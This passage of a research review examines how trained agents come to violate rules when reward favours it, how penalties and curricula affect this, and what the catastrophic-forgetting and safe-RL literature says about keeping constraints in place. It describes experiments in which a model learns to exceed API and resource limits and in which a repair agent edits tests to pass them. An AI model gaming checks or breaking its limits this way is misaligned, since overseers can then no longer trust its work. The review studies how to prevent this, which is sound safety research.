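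But the harmless tasks that made up most of the 25% mixture only delayed the learning. A longer run with that mixture reached 97.9% on API and 83.3% on Allocation after 128 updates. It used 256 tasks with eight attempts at each, so about 512 attempts at tasks that rewarded violations were enough to produce these results.

Those tasks, however, rewarded the agent for making extra calls, which their instructions allowed. The agent may have learned to make as many calls as possible and then ignored the limit in the restricted tasks. Small repairs rarely reward an agent for editing tests, so mixing them into later training might offer more protection than Shen's ordinary tasks did. But the experiment doesn't show that this would outweigh a large reward for editing tests in the other repairs.

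### Adding the penalty later

Shen also tested whether a penalty can reverse violations a model has already learned. Shen took a copy trained on task reward and continued training it in two ways, with and without the penalty. Workshop is a version of Allocation set in a different scenario.

| Tasks | Violations after more training on task reward | Violations after more training with the penalty |
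|---|---|---|
| API | 44 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Allocation | 43 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Workshop | 46 of 48 | 35 of 48 |

The late penalty helped, and the model did about as much authorized work as before, or more. But the model still broke the API limit in 71% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for the model that had faced the penalty from the beginning. The two experiments used separate training runs and different sets of test tasks, so the timing of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

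A late penalty might work slowly because the training algorithm compares each attempt only with others at the same task. If all the attempts in a group break the rule, the penalty lowers their scores equally and has no effect on which ones the algorithm reinforces. At a violation rate of 92%, about half of all groups of eight would consist entirely of violations. A penalty from the start avoids this because most groups still contain honest attempts, whose scores rise relative to those of the violations. Shen did not test this explanation, but a developer could test it by adding honest examples to the groups.

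The opposite order matters more for the repair agent, because it learns the rule first. Shen did not train a model with the penalty and then continue on task reward alone, so the experiments don't show how long the learned compliance would have lasted or whether it would have slowed the return of violations.

### Transfer to unfamiliar workflows

Compliance learned on one kind of task carried over to some others. Shen tested the models trained on API and Allocation in a release process where the requirements change during the work. For example, after the agent finishes a correct product and gets approval, the owner might revise the rules so that publishing requires a new report and a new approval. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent finished the task without breaking any rule.

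| Unfamiliar workflow | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirements change | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Evidence requirements and outside permissions change | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

All three models completed the real work in both workflows, so the differences between them come from how well they followed the rules, not from ability. The starting model is a better baseline than the other trained model for judging what the penalty taught. In the first workflow, the two trained models differ by 36 percentage points. About 14 of those points are there because training on task reward made the model worse than the starting model, and the other 22 are the penalized model's improvement over the starting model. In the second workflow, the penalized model still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts.

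Transfer was weaker when the training and test tasks had less in common. Shen trained copies only on Validation and tested them on 32 new Allocation tasks. The copy trained on task reward exceeded its limit in 46 of 62 attempts. The penalized copy did so in 39 of 62, as often as the starting model. Training the model to be honest about software checks had not made it more careful with resources, but the penalized copy avoided the extra violations that came from training on task reward alone.

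None of these tests arranged tasks from easy to hard, and some of the new workflows differed from the training tasks in rules as much as in difficulty. Shen also used only one trained copy of the model for each condition, so the results don't show how much they would vary if the training were repeated. All the main results come from a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Shen expects stronger models to commit fewer violations at the start but suspects that they could learn subtler ones, and did not have the computing resources to test this.

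## How later training overwrites earlier behavior in neural networks

Catastrophic forgetting can affect anything a network has learned. An agent can lose a rule this way even when breaking it brings no extra reward. Most of the research concerns ordinary skills, such as classifying images or solving puzzles, so the findings can explain how training might overwrite a rule but not how often this happens to safety behaviors.

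Later training can overwrite earlier behavior because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Each update during training on task B moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on B. If the training data contain no examples of an earlier task A, an update that worsens performance on A produces no error that would correct it.

### A model with two weights

Later training can overwrite earlier behavior even in a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂. Given an input (x₁, x₂), the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Task B has the input (0.8, 0.6) and the target 0. The model can solve both tasks at once, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ ≈ −1.33.

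As Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, a model like this, trained until its error on the current task is gone, ends at the solution closest to where it started. For inputs of length 1, as here, the result is

new weights = old weights + (target − prediction) × input

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
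| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Train on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Train on B | 0.36 | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Train on A again | 1 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Train on B again | 0.59 | −0.79 | 0.41 | 0 |
| After ten cycles | 0.99 | −1.32 | 0.01 | 0 |

After training on A, the model could have solved B by lowering w₂ to −1.33 and leaving w₁ alone. Training instead made a shorter move that also solves B but lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.36. This damages performance on A because both predictions depend on w₁, even though nothing in task B rewards a wrong answer on A.

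Retraining on A removes the error, and the next round on B does less damage. The error on A after each round on B is 0.64 times what it was a cycle earlier, where 0.64 is the square of the 0.8 overlap between the inputs. After n cycles this error is 0.64ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at the seventh cycle.

In this example, more overlap always means more forgetting, because similar inputs with different targets require large weights. Evron and colleagues instead limit the size of the weights that solve both tasks. If those weights have a length of at most 1 and θ is the angle between the inputs, the squared error on A after n cycles is at most

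(cos²θ)^(2n−1) × sin²θ

After one cycle, interference is largest, at 0.25, when the inputs are 45 degrees apart, and it is zero when they are identical or at right angles. After ten cycles, it is below one in a million at 45 degrees, but at 10 degrees it has only fallen from 0.029 to 0.017. Very similar tasks therefore interfere little at first, but the interference takes many cycles to remove.

Larger networks can also forget most when tasks are moderately similar. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) traced this to the hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. When a new task was nearly the same as the old one, their network reused the unit it had already trained and changed it little. For an unrelated task, it mostly activated an unused unit. For a moderately similar task, it partly reused the old unit and partly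 activated an unused one, and the changes to the old unit damaged performance on the old task. Small and large repairs have much in common but differ in length and structure, so they may well fall in this middle range.

### How much task order matters in theory

Evron and colleagues also calculated how much a model can forget over a long sequence of tasks. Their model has d weights and learns T tasks over k rounds, training on one task in each round until its error on that task is zero. Forgetting is the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, improved the results for tasks in random order. The table leaves out constant factors.

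| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary, each task once | Can approach 1 |
| Fixed cycle | At most T²/√k or T²d/k, whichever is smaller |
| Random, with repeats (2022) | At most d/k |
| Random, with repeats (2025) | At most 1/k^0.25 |
| Random, each task once (2025) | At most 1/T^0.25 |

The last row means that a random order can prevent catastrophic forgetting even if no task repeats, provided the sequence is long enough. Halving the bound requires 16 times as many tasks.

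In the sequence that produces almost complete forgetting, consecutive tasks are very similar, so each round brings the weights only slightly closer to a solution for all the tasks. The final task, however, has almost nothing in common with most of the earlier ones. A gradual curriculum could have both features, so making each step small does not guarantee that a model will retain what it learned first. But the researchers built this sequence as a worst case, and ordinary curricula may cause much less forgetting.

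These results also assume that some set of weights solves every task perfectly. That assumption fails if training penalizes editing tests on small repairs but rewards it on large ones, unless the agent learns to treat the two differently. Mixing the tasks can keep training from accidentally weakening a rule, but it doesn't remove a reward for breaking the rule.

### Why people sometimes learn better in blocks

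Theory and experiments with standard networks both favor mixing tasks, but people sometimes learn better by practicing one task at a time. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy et al., 2022) reanalyzes an experiment in which people learned which trees to plant in two gardens. The reward depended on how leafy a tree was in the north garden and on how many branches it had in the south garden. A picture of the garden appeared before each tree. On a test that mixed the gardens, people who had practiced them in separate blocks were more accurate than people who had practiced them mixed together.

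A standard network did the opposite on a simplified version of the task. It reached 100% accuracy on both rules with interleaved training, but after blocked training it applied the later rule to the earlier task as well. The cue that identified the task never changed within a block, so the network could succeed without using it. About 20% of the hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature in only one of the tasks under interleaved training, but none did under blocked training.

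If a developer's instructions for every small repair include the same ban on editing tests, the agent can learn to leave tests alone without learning to use the ban as a cue. Repeating the ban during later training might then do little to protect the behavior.

Flesch and colleagues reproduced the human pattern with two changes to the network. They let some of the cue signal from earlier trials carry over into the current one, which caused confusion when the tasks kept switching. They also added Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. This linked each task's cue to the hidden units that carried the relevant information, so training on one task no longer disturbed the other.

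In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues, 2022), a network learned to rank 16 people by popularity and by competence, and a hand-built control signal activated a different half of its hidden units for each ranking. With this signal, the network no longer forgot the first ranking when it learned the two in separate blocks. When 90% of the previous control signal carried over to the next trial, the network performed worse after interleaved training than after blocked training. Weakening the signal removed that disadvantage, and the network still performed well after blocked training.

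If a network keeps tasks completely separate, what it learns on one can't help it with another. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three designs that learned four mathematical functions, which had a part in common, one after another. A standard network learned the later functions faster but badly forgot the earlier ones. A design with a separate network for each function forgot nothing but had to learn each one from scratch. The paper's own design, which shared weights but gave each context its own signal, learned the later functions faster and forgot only a little. Like people, it also learned better from blocked practice in a task about predicting events in a café and a bar. For the repair agent, complete separation would protect the rule on small repairs but keep it from extending to large ones.

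These models show that people's results are compatible with learning in a neural network, but not that the brain learns this way. They also suggest why interleaving affects people and plain networks differently. Interleaving helps a network because examples of the old task keep producing errors, which correct the shared weights whenever the new task changes them too much. In motor learning, the leading explanations are that switching makes people compare the tasks or rebuild a forgotten plan, and a network does neither. Retroactive inhibition would help explain the benefit in both, but the evidence for it in people is mixed.

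*Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot whose training was modeled on human learning. The robot learned to predict the effects of its actions, switching to whichever task it was currently improving on, and it learned better than a robot trained on one task at a time. This improvement is not evidence that the robot learns as people do, because overwriting alone would give a network trained on interleaved tasks that advantage.

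Schedules designed for human memory may not suit networks either. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) tested Leitner and SuperMemo, two systems people use to time their revision, on agents learning 15 grid-world tasks. A standard method that chooses tasks by the agent's prediction errors finished with a higher average score, although the results overlapped considerably. Choosing tasks at random did almost as well on average.

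### Learning from the prompt instead of the weights

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compares this in-context learning with in-weight learning, the usual kind. The networks sorted items into two categories, which depended on a single feature in one version of the task and on two features together in the other.

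Networks that learned only through their weights did better with interleaved examples in both versions. The researchers then trained a network on many similar tasks until it could learn a new one from 32 examples in its prompt. This network did better when the examples came in blocks, at least partly because its earlier training had used only blocked examples.

The researchers then let the same network learn both from the prompt and through weight changes. When one feature determined the category and the examples came in blocks, the network solved the task from the prompt and made few errors, so its weights barely changed. When the category depended on both features, in-context learning failed. The resulting errors caused larger weight changes, and blocked training led to catastrophic forgetting. Training on hard repairs might likewise overwrite more earlier behavior than training on easy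 ones, because the agent fails more often. This is a guess, since the experiment used small networks and simple categories.

A different form of forgetting occurs during in-context learning. In the mathematical model of *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), earlier tasks influence the output less as later ones fill the prompt, even though the earlier text is still in it. Something similar may explain why the models in Gamage's experiment stopped following formatting rules in long sessions.

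Interleaving is also less reliable for agents that improve by rewriting a prompt they use for every task. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) reports that one such method, GEPA, gained 5.8 percentage points over its starting prompt when tasks came in blocks but only 0.9 when they were mixed. A different method, Meta-Harness, gained 0.8 points with blocks and 1.9 with mixing.

### Forgetting on the way from easy to hard

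Training on hard tasks does not always maintain the skills learned on easy ones, even though easy tasks are often parts of harder ones. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained a network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. To solve a puzzle with 16 boxes, they started with versions with the same walls but only two boxes and two goals. They added a box whenever the success rate stopped improving.

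For each number of boxes, Feng and colleagues saved a copy of the network when it first reached 95% success, then tested every copy on 500 puzzles of each size. The copy from the 13-box stage could already solve the full puzzle, so the skill extended to harder cases. But the copies trained on more boxes did worse on puzzles with few boxes. At each stage, the researchers had trained the network only on data from that stage. On eight-box puzzles, the final network chose moves less accurately than the copy from the eight-box stage, so its search for a solution was less focused.

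Retraining an agent on tasks it is starting to forget can prevent further forgetting. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, trained agents to obtain any of 107 items in the game Minecraft, where many items require others first. When the curriculum concentrated on items whose success rate was rising, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large fraction of the items it had learned. A curriculum that also returned to items whose success rate was falling prevented these cycles. By the end of training, the agent could obtain 82 items at least 5% of the time.

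An agent that practiced all the items equally reached only 17, but it also lacked a bonus for exploring, which accounts for part of the difference. The researchers ran each method only once because a run took 21 days on 32 processors. A similar scheme for the repair agent would track violations on small repairs during later training and bring those repairs back when violations increased, though it would react only after some of the behavior had been lost.

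Training on an easier task can also overwrite behavior learned on a harder one. Speckmann and Eimer trained an agent to cross a grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time, then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the crossing fell to 10% or less. They repeated this cycle many times, and the agent could always relearn the crossing. In six of ten runs, it took longer to forget the crossing as the cycles went on, while in the other four it forgot at a steady pace.

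They also found that practice on one task can maintain another. Training the agent on either of two door-unlocking tasks, Unlock and DoorKey, improved its performance on both, but practice on Unlock helped DoorKey more than the reverse. A developer with limited time to revisit old tasks would therefore do better to find out which ones maintain the others than to revisit them all equally.

Saving a copy of the agent before the hard stage offers some protection, but the copy may be a poor starting point for further training. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, trained agents on increasingly complex grid tasks and had them return to earlier ones. For each task, their method kept many policies that succeeded in different ways. When a task came back, the method briefly tried several and continued with the one that seemed easiest to adapt. This restored performance faster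 than methods that kept a single policy. The best policy on an old task was often not the best starting point for the next one.

### When another order works better

The strongest evidence for starting with simple cases comes from an experiment that gave people and networks the same sequences of examples. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to classify eight drawings of bugs as good or bad. A rule about one feature, such as the wings, worked for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. One group saw no exceptions at first, then a share that rose to half. A second group had the reverse order, and a third had a constant share of one quarter. Everyone saw each bug equally often in total.

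| Order | People who learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues propose that learners first settle on the simplest rule and stop using the other features, and that a concentrated run of exceptions then forces them to use those features again. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, the simple-to-complex order helped more if people had first practiced a task in which only one feature mattered.

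The groups also differed in their last block, where exceptions made up half of the trials in the simple-to-complex order and none in the reverse order. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers gave every network 48 more trials with the constant mix. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order for exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The harm from the reverse order disappeared, and so did a small loss of accuracy that the simple-to-complex order had caused in networks on bugs that followed the rule. A short mixed block at the end of training may therefore repair much of the damage from a curriculum, at least in a small network. The researchers did not test this on people.

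In the simple-to-complex order, at least half the bugs in every block still followed the rule, so the result supports adding hard cases to easy ones more than it supports replacing the easy ones.

*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) uses a simplified model to derive two principles for ordering tasks by typicality and similarity rather than difficulty. Training should begin with the least representative task and end with the most typical, and neighboring tasks should be dissimilar. Both principles improved performance on standard image-classification datasets. An easy-to-hard curriculum could easily violate both, since consecutive stages are usually similar and the hardest tasks may be the most unusual.

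By contrast, *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds mathematically that starting with the tasks with the strongest signal reduces forgetting and helps the model learn tasks with weaker signals. The tasks with the strongest signal would often be the easy ones. The two results can both hold, because a task can have a strong signal and still be unlike the rest.

No simple rule for ordering tasks is safe for every set of tasks. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) studies rules that pick each next task based on the model's current weights. For some sets of tasks, these rules cause catastrophic forgetting that a random order would avoid in a long enough sequence. In an example with 999 tasks, the error on earlier tasks slowly increased during training.

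### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into later training. These examples can be stored data or imitations generated by a model. Alternating between A and B in the two-weight model is a simple form of replay. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, replaying old examples more often generally reduced forgetting.

For the repair agent, replay would mean training again on small repairs with the penalty for editing tests still in place. Without the penalty, the agent would keep practicing repairs but get no training signal against editing tests. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* shows that even with replay, a model can forget a task if later tasks add too little signal in the same direction.

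Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, does without old examples during later training. It estimates how important each weight was for the old task and makes the important ones harder to change. The training loss on a new task B becomes

L_B(w) + (c/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and c sets the overall strength. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that weight.

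In the two-weight model, task A depends only on w₁, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. EWC therefore holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free to change. Training on B eventually reaches the weights that solve both tasks.

EWC works less well when a task depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the model first learns the input (0.8, 0.6) with target 1, then the input (1, 0) with target 0. Ordinary training leaves an error of 0.64 on the old task. EWC with c = 1 reduces this to 0.39 but leaves an error of 0.31 on the new task, even though the weights 0 and 1.67 would solve both. This happens because EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, even when the changes together would leave the old task's output the same.

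Lee and colleagues compared replay with EWC. Replay worked much better when the tasks were nearly identical or unrelated, but EWC preserved the old task better when the two were moderately similar. In that middle range, replay even did worse than training a new network on both tasks together. Retraining an agent from scratch on a mixture of tasks may therefore sometimes work better than modifying the existing one.

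EWC may also be weak at protecting rules that an agent already follows well. If an agent answers yes to a yes-or-no choice with probability p, the Fisher information of the score behind that choice is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent is undecided but only about 0.02 when it edits tests 2% of the time. Other things being equal, EWC would give the weights that keep violations rare less than a tenth of the protection it gives the weights behind an even choice.

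## Safety constraints in simulated robots trained from easy to hard

Experiments on simulated robots and video-game characters come closest to testing whether an agent keeps to a constraint as its tasks get harder. In some, agents trained on increasingly difficult levels. In others, researchers changed a robot's body or task and later changed it back, so they could see what the robot had lost in between. None of the experiments combined increasing difficulty with a return to earlier conditions.

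All of them measure safety by a cost. Unlike a violation rate, the cost also reflects how often or how badly the agent breaks the constraint within one attempt.

### Harder levels under a cost limit

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents tasks with three levels of difficulty in the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items, and every harmful item it picks up adds 1 to its cost. Level 1 has 30 health vials and 40 harmful items. Level 3 has 10 vials and 80 harmful items, and the lights periodically go out. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at moving enemies, and every bystander it kills adds 1 to its cost. On higher levels, the enemies are fewer, faster and farther away, and there are more bystanders.

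Tomilin and colleagues used PPO-PID. It combines proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, with the faster-reacting penalty that Stooke and colleagues developed. One agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, and another trained for all 300 million steps on level 3. The table gives both agents' results on level 3.

| Task | Training | Reward | Cost |
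|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Curriculum | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Curriculum | 15.32 | 5.22 |

The curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage. The cost limit seems to have been about 5, because PPO-PID settled near that figure on every level of both tasks. If so, the curriculum agent in Remedy Rush used more of the permitted cost than the other agent did. Training PPO-PID longer on level 3, for 500 million steps, did not fully make up the difference in reward. It earned 13.51 in Remedy Rush and 14.51 in Collateral Damage. A human player earned 36.91 on level 3 of Remedy Rush at a cost of 4.22, so even the curriculum agent was far from the best safe play.

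Tomilin and colleagues think the easier levels helped the agent explore and kept it from becoming too cautious. In another of their results, an agent trained on reward minus cost was so cautious on level 3 of Remedy Rush that it collected almost nothing, earning a reward of 0.01 at a cost of 0.02. A low cost is therefore informative only alongside the reward. The researchers chose these two tasks because PPO-PID did much worse on their higher levels, so the benefit of training on easier levels first may be smaller on other tasks.

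*CRAX* reports mixed results from a similar comparison on simulated robots, using several algorithms. The curriculum did not help a small robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards (Point Goal). It helped a jointed arm reach targets (Reacher Reach) with every algorithm except PPO-PID, the one that had benefited in Doom. It also improved the performance of a two-legged robot that had to avoid stepping in hazard zones (Walker Pathway) and of a humanoid that had to move forward while staying low (Humanoid Height).

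For comparison, the next table gives the reward, with the cost in parentheses, after training on a single level. Plain PPO does not use the cost, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty to keep the cost below a limit of 25.

| Task | Plain PPO, level 1 | Plain PPO, level 3 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 25.7 (192.7) | 34.3 (24.9) | 7.0 (18.8) |
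| Reacher Reach | 205.9 (84.8) | 206.2 (105.6) | 100.2 (23.9) | 18.5 (23.1) |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 (15.0) | 11,025 (36.7) | 8,974 (16.6) | 2,076 (14.8) |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 (20.2) | 3,868 (53.8) | 2,793 (6.4) | 1,984 (6.2) |

Even plain PPO stayed within the limit on level 1 of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. A developer who tested it only on level 1 would have had no sign that the same training would exceed the limit on level 3.

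A curriculum that begins on such a level lets the robot learn to move before the constraint restricts it, which might be why the curriculum helped in both tasks. But this may not explain why it helped the arm, since plain PPO far exceeded the arm's limit even on level 1.

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on level 3 of all four tasks, but in three of them it earned about 80% less reward than on level 1. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since harder levels leave fewer safe ways to earn reward. The gains from the curriculum suggest that PPO-Lagrangian also lost some reward by failing to find safe ways that did exist.

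These experiments measured how well agents learned the hardest level, not whether they kept what they learned on easier ones. Neither Tomilin and colleagues nor *CRAX* reports a retest on levels 1 and 2 after training on level 3. They also don't report the cost just after an agent moved up a level, when a penalty that had adjusted to easy tasks might be too weak. A developer could check whether agents keep what they learned by saving a copy after each level and testing every copy on all three, as Feng and colleagues did with Sokoban.

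The agents also trained under a cost limit on every level, so the results don't show what would happen if later training had no limit. In some tasks, the rule changed between levels too. Level 3 of Humanoid Height lowers the permitted height from 1.30 to 1.00 meters, so a robot that moved exactly as it had on level 1 could start breaking the rule without having forgotten anything.

*CRAX* also describes training robots on the task before applying a cost limit. Plain PPO trained on level 3 for half the steps, and an algorithm with a cost limit continued from its weights for the other half. This helped only in Walker Pathway. In Reacher Reach, all but one of the algorithms ended up above the limit. Shen had similar trouble removing violations with a penalty introduced late in training. In *CRAX*, however, the algorithms with a cost limit had only half the usual number of steps, so some of them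 may have needed more time.

### Safeguards during training

A developer can prevent safety violations while the agent learns, instead of only penalizing them. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to fitting training wheels to a child's bicycle. Their system has several safeguards, each of which moves the agent back to a safe position when it enters a dangerous one. An automatic teacher decides when to switch from one safeguard to the next. It tries a sequence on one agent, checks how well that agent performs at the end, and adjusts the sequence for the next agent.

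In one experiment, learners had to land a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground. A narrow safeguard made learning easier but kept the craft out of large parts of the space it might later have to cross. A wide safeguard allowed more freedom but slowed learning. The best strategy the teacher found was to start with the narrow safeguard and then switch to the wide one. The table shows averages for ten learners in each group.

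| Safeguard | Failures during training | Failure rate afterwards, without a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

The learners with the fewest failures during training failed most often once they were on their own. The narrow safeguard had prevented accidents by keeping them out of certain situations, so they hadn't learned to avoid accidents there. Learners trained with the teacher's sequence ended up nearly as safe as those that had crashed over a thousand times. The sequence also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller network. The final failure rate with noisy sensors was 10.5%, compared with 11.8% without safeguards, and the rate with a smaller network was 6.6%, compared with 6.1% without safeguards.

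Turchetta and colleagues also prove when safety will outlast a safeguard. Let κ be the permitted average number of failures per attempt. While safeguard i is in place, let κᵢ be the limit on failures and τᵢ the limit on rescues. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

then any policy that stays within both limits under the safeguard will also meet the original limit without it. This is because, once the safeguard is gone, the learner can fail only where it used to fail or where it used to need rescuing. If the permitted rate is one failure in 20 attempts and the safeguard prevents every failure, the learner may need at most one rescue in 20 attempts.

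For the repair agent, a developer could lock the test files during training. Edits to those files would then fail and earn no reward, but the agent might keep trying and succeed as soon as the lock was gone, so the developer would have to count and penalize the blocked attempts. The landing experiment only partly resembles a progression from small to large repairs, because the safeguards changed while the task stayed the same.

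Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) instead use a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. They train the critic on simpler tasks, then use it to rule out risky actions on later ones. If the critic stays fixed, later training can't overwrite it, though it might overwrite a rule in the agent's own weights. But the critic's estimates may be wrong in situations that never came up in the simpler tasks.

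More recent work chooses training situations by how confident the developer can be that the agent is safe in them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled attempts to map two sets of situations, one in which the agent meets a strict limit on violations and a larger one in which it meets a looser limit. The method then generates new starting points in the larger set but outside the smaller one, and trains the agent further from those. A developer could similarly concentrate on repairs in which the agent usually, but not yet reliably, leaves the tests alone.

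### Robots that lose and regain a leg

Unlike the curriculum experiments, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) retested robots on an earlier task. The researchers trained a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant to travel as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, they removed or restored one of HalfCheetah's legs or two of Ant's. The robots were intact in four of the eight stages, and the speed limit never changed.

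The speed limit resembles the ban on editing tests in two ways, although the stages did not run from easy to hard. Obeying the limit takes little skill, since a robot that can barely walk will rarely go too fast. Obeying it also lowers the reward, because a faster robot travels farther.

Coursey and colleagues compared three methods:

- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within its limit.
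- PPO+EWC uses elastic weight consolidation to protect the weights that mattered for earlier bodies. Its training has no term for the speed limit.
- Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with a fixed penalty weight of 5, applied at every step in which the robot is over the speed limit.

To measure cost, the researchers added up all the cost a robot incurred while training with a given body, then divided by the number of stages in which it had that body. They measured forgetting as

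100 × (last reward − reward on return) / |last reward|

where the last reward comes from the end of the previous stage with the same body. A robot that left a stage earning 2,000 and came back earning 1,000 would have forgotten 50%. A negative figure means the robot did better on its return. The table gives the results for the intact bodies, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot | Method | Cost | Forgetting | Final reward |
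|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO+EWC | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |
| Ant | CPO | 874 | 15.1% | 2,901 |
| Ant | PPO+EWC | 11,543 | −402.2% | 3,973 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 323 | −507.2% | 2,881 |

Nothing in PPO+EWC's training discouraged speeding, so EWC had no restraint to preserve, and the method's high cost was not caused by forgetting.

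Safe EWC earned less reward than PPO+EWC because it obeyed the speed limit. HalfCheetah gains one point of reward per step for each meter per second of speed, and loses five points whenever it exceeds the limit. Speeding would increase net reward only if the robot could exceed the limit by more than five meters per second, so the penalty was probably much larger than the difference in reward between the two methods.

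Ant's figures are large and negative because the robot had barely learned to walk when its body first changed. Training with missing legs then improved its walking, and when the intact body returned, Safe EWC earned about six times as much reward as it had the first time.

### Whether a low cost leads to forgetting

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a follow-up by the same group, tests more methods and adds a robot arm. The arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then do all three again. The paper also measures forgetting differently, dividing the drop in reward when the agent returns to a task by how much the agent had improved through training. A score of 0.5 means the agent lost half of its improvement. For the arm, the score uses success rate instead of reward.

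| Method | HalfCheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
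| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

The researchers conclude that keeping an agent safe is fundamentally in tension with preventing it from forgetting. Their results support a narrower claim, because most of the extra forgetting came from CPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO-PID had less than a tenth of plain PPO's safety cost and forgot no more than plain PPO did. On Ant, CPO had a forgetting score of 0.303, while PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID both scored below plain PPO's 0.022.

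CPO may forget more for reasons unrelated to safety. It builds on a different algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and on Ant it learned faster than the other methods. A robot that has mastered a task can lose more performance when its body changes, and has less room to offset the loss by improving. The study did not test TRPO without a cost limit, so it cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of the algorithm.

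A low forgetting score can also mean that an agent had little to forget. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.025 with the arm but completed only 12% of its attempts. On HalfCheetah, a version of PPO with replay had the lowest forgetting (0.173) but also by far the lowest reward (505). The arm's costs are also hard to compare because they varied widely between runs, with plain PPO averaging 112,210 with a standard deviation of 245,724.

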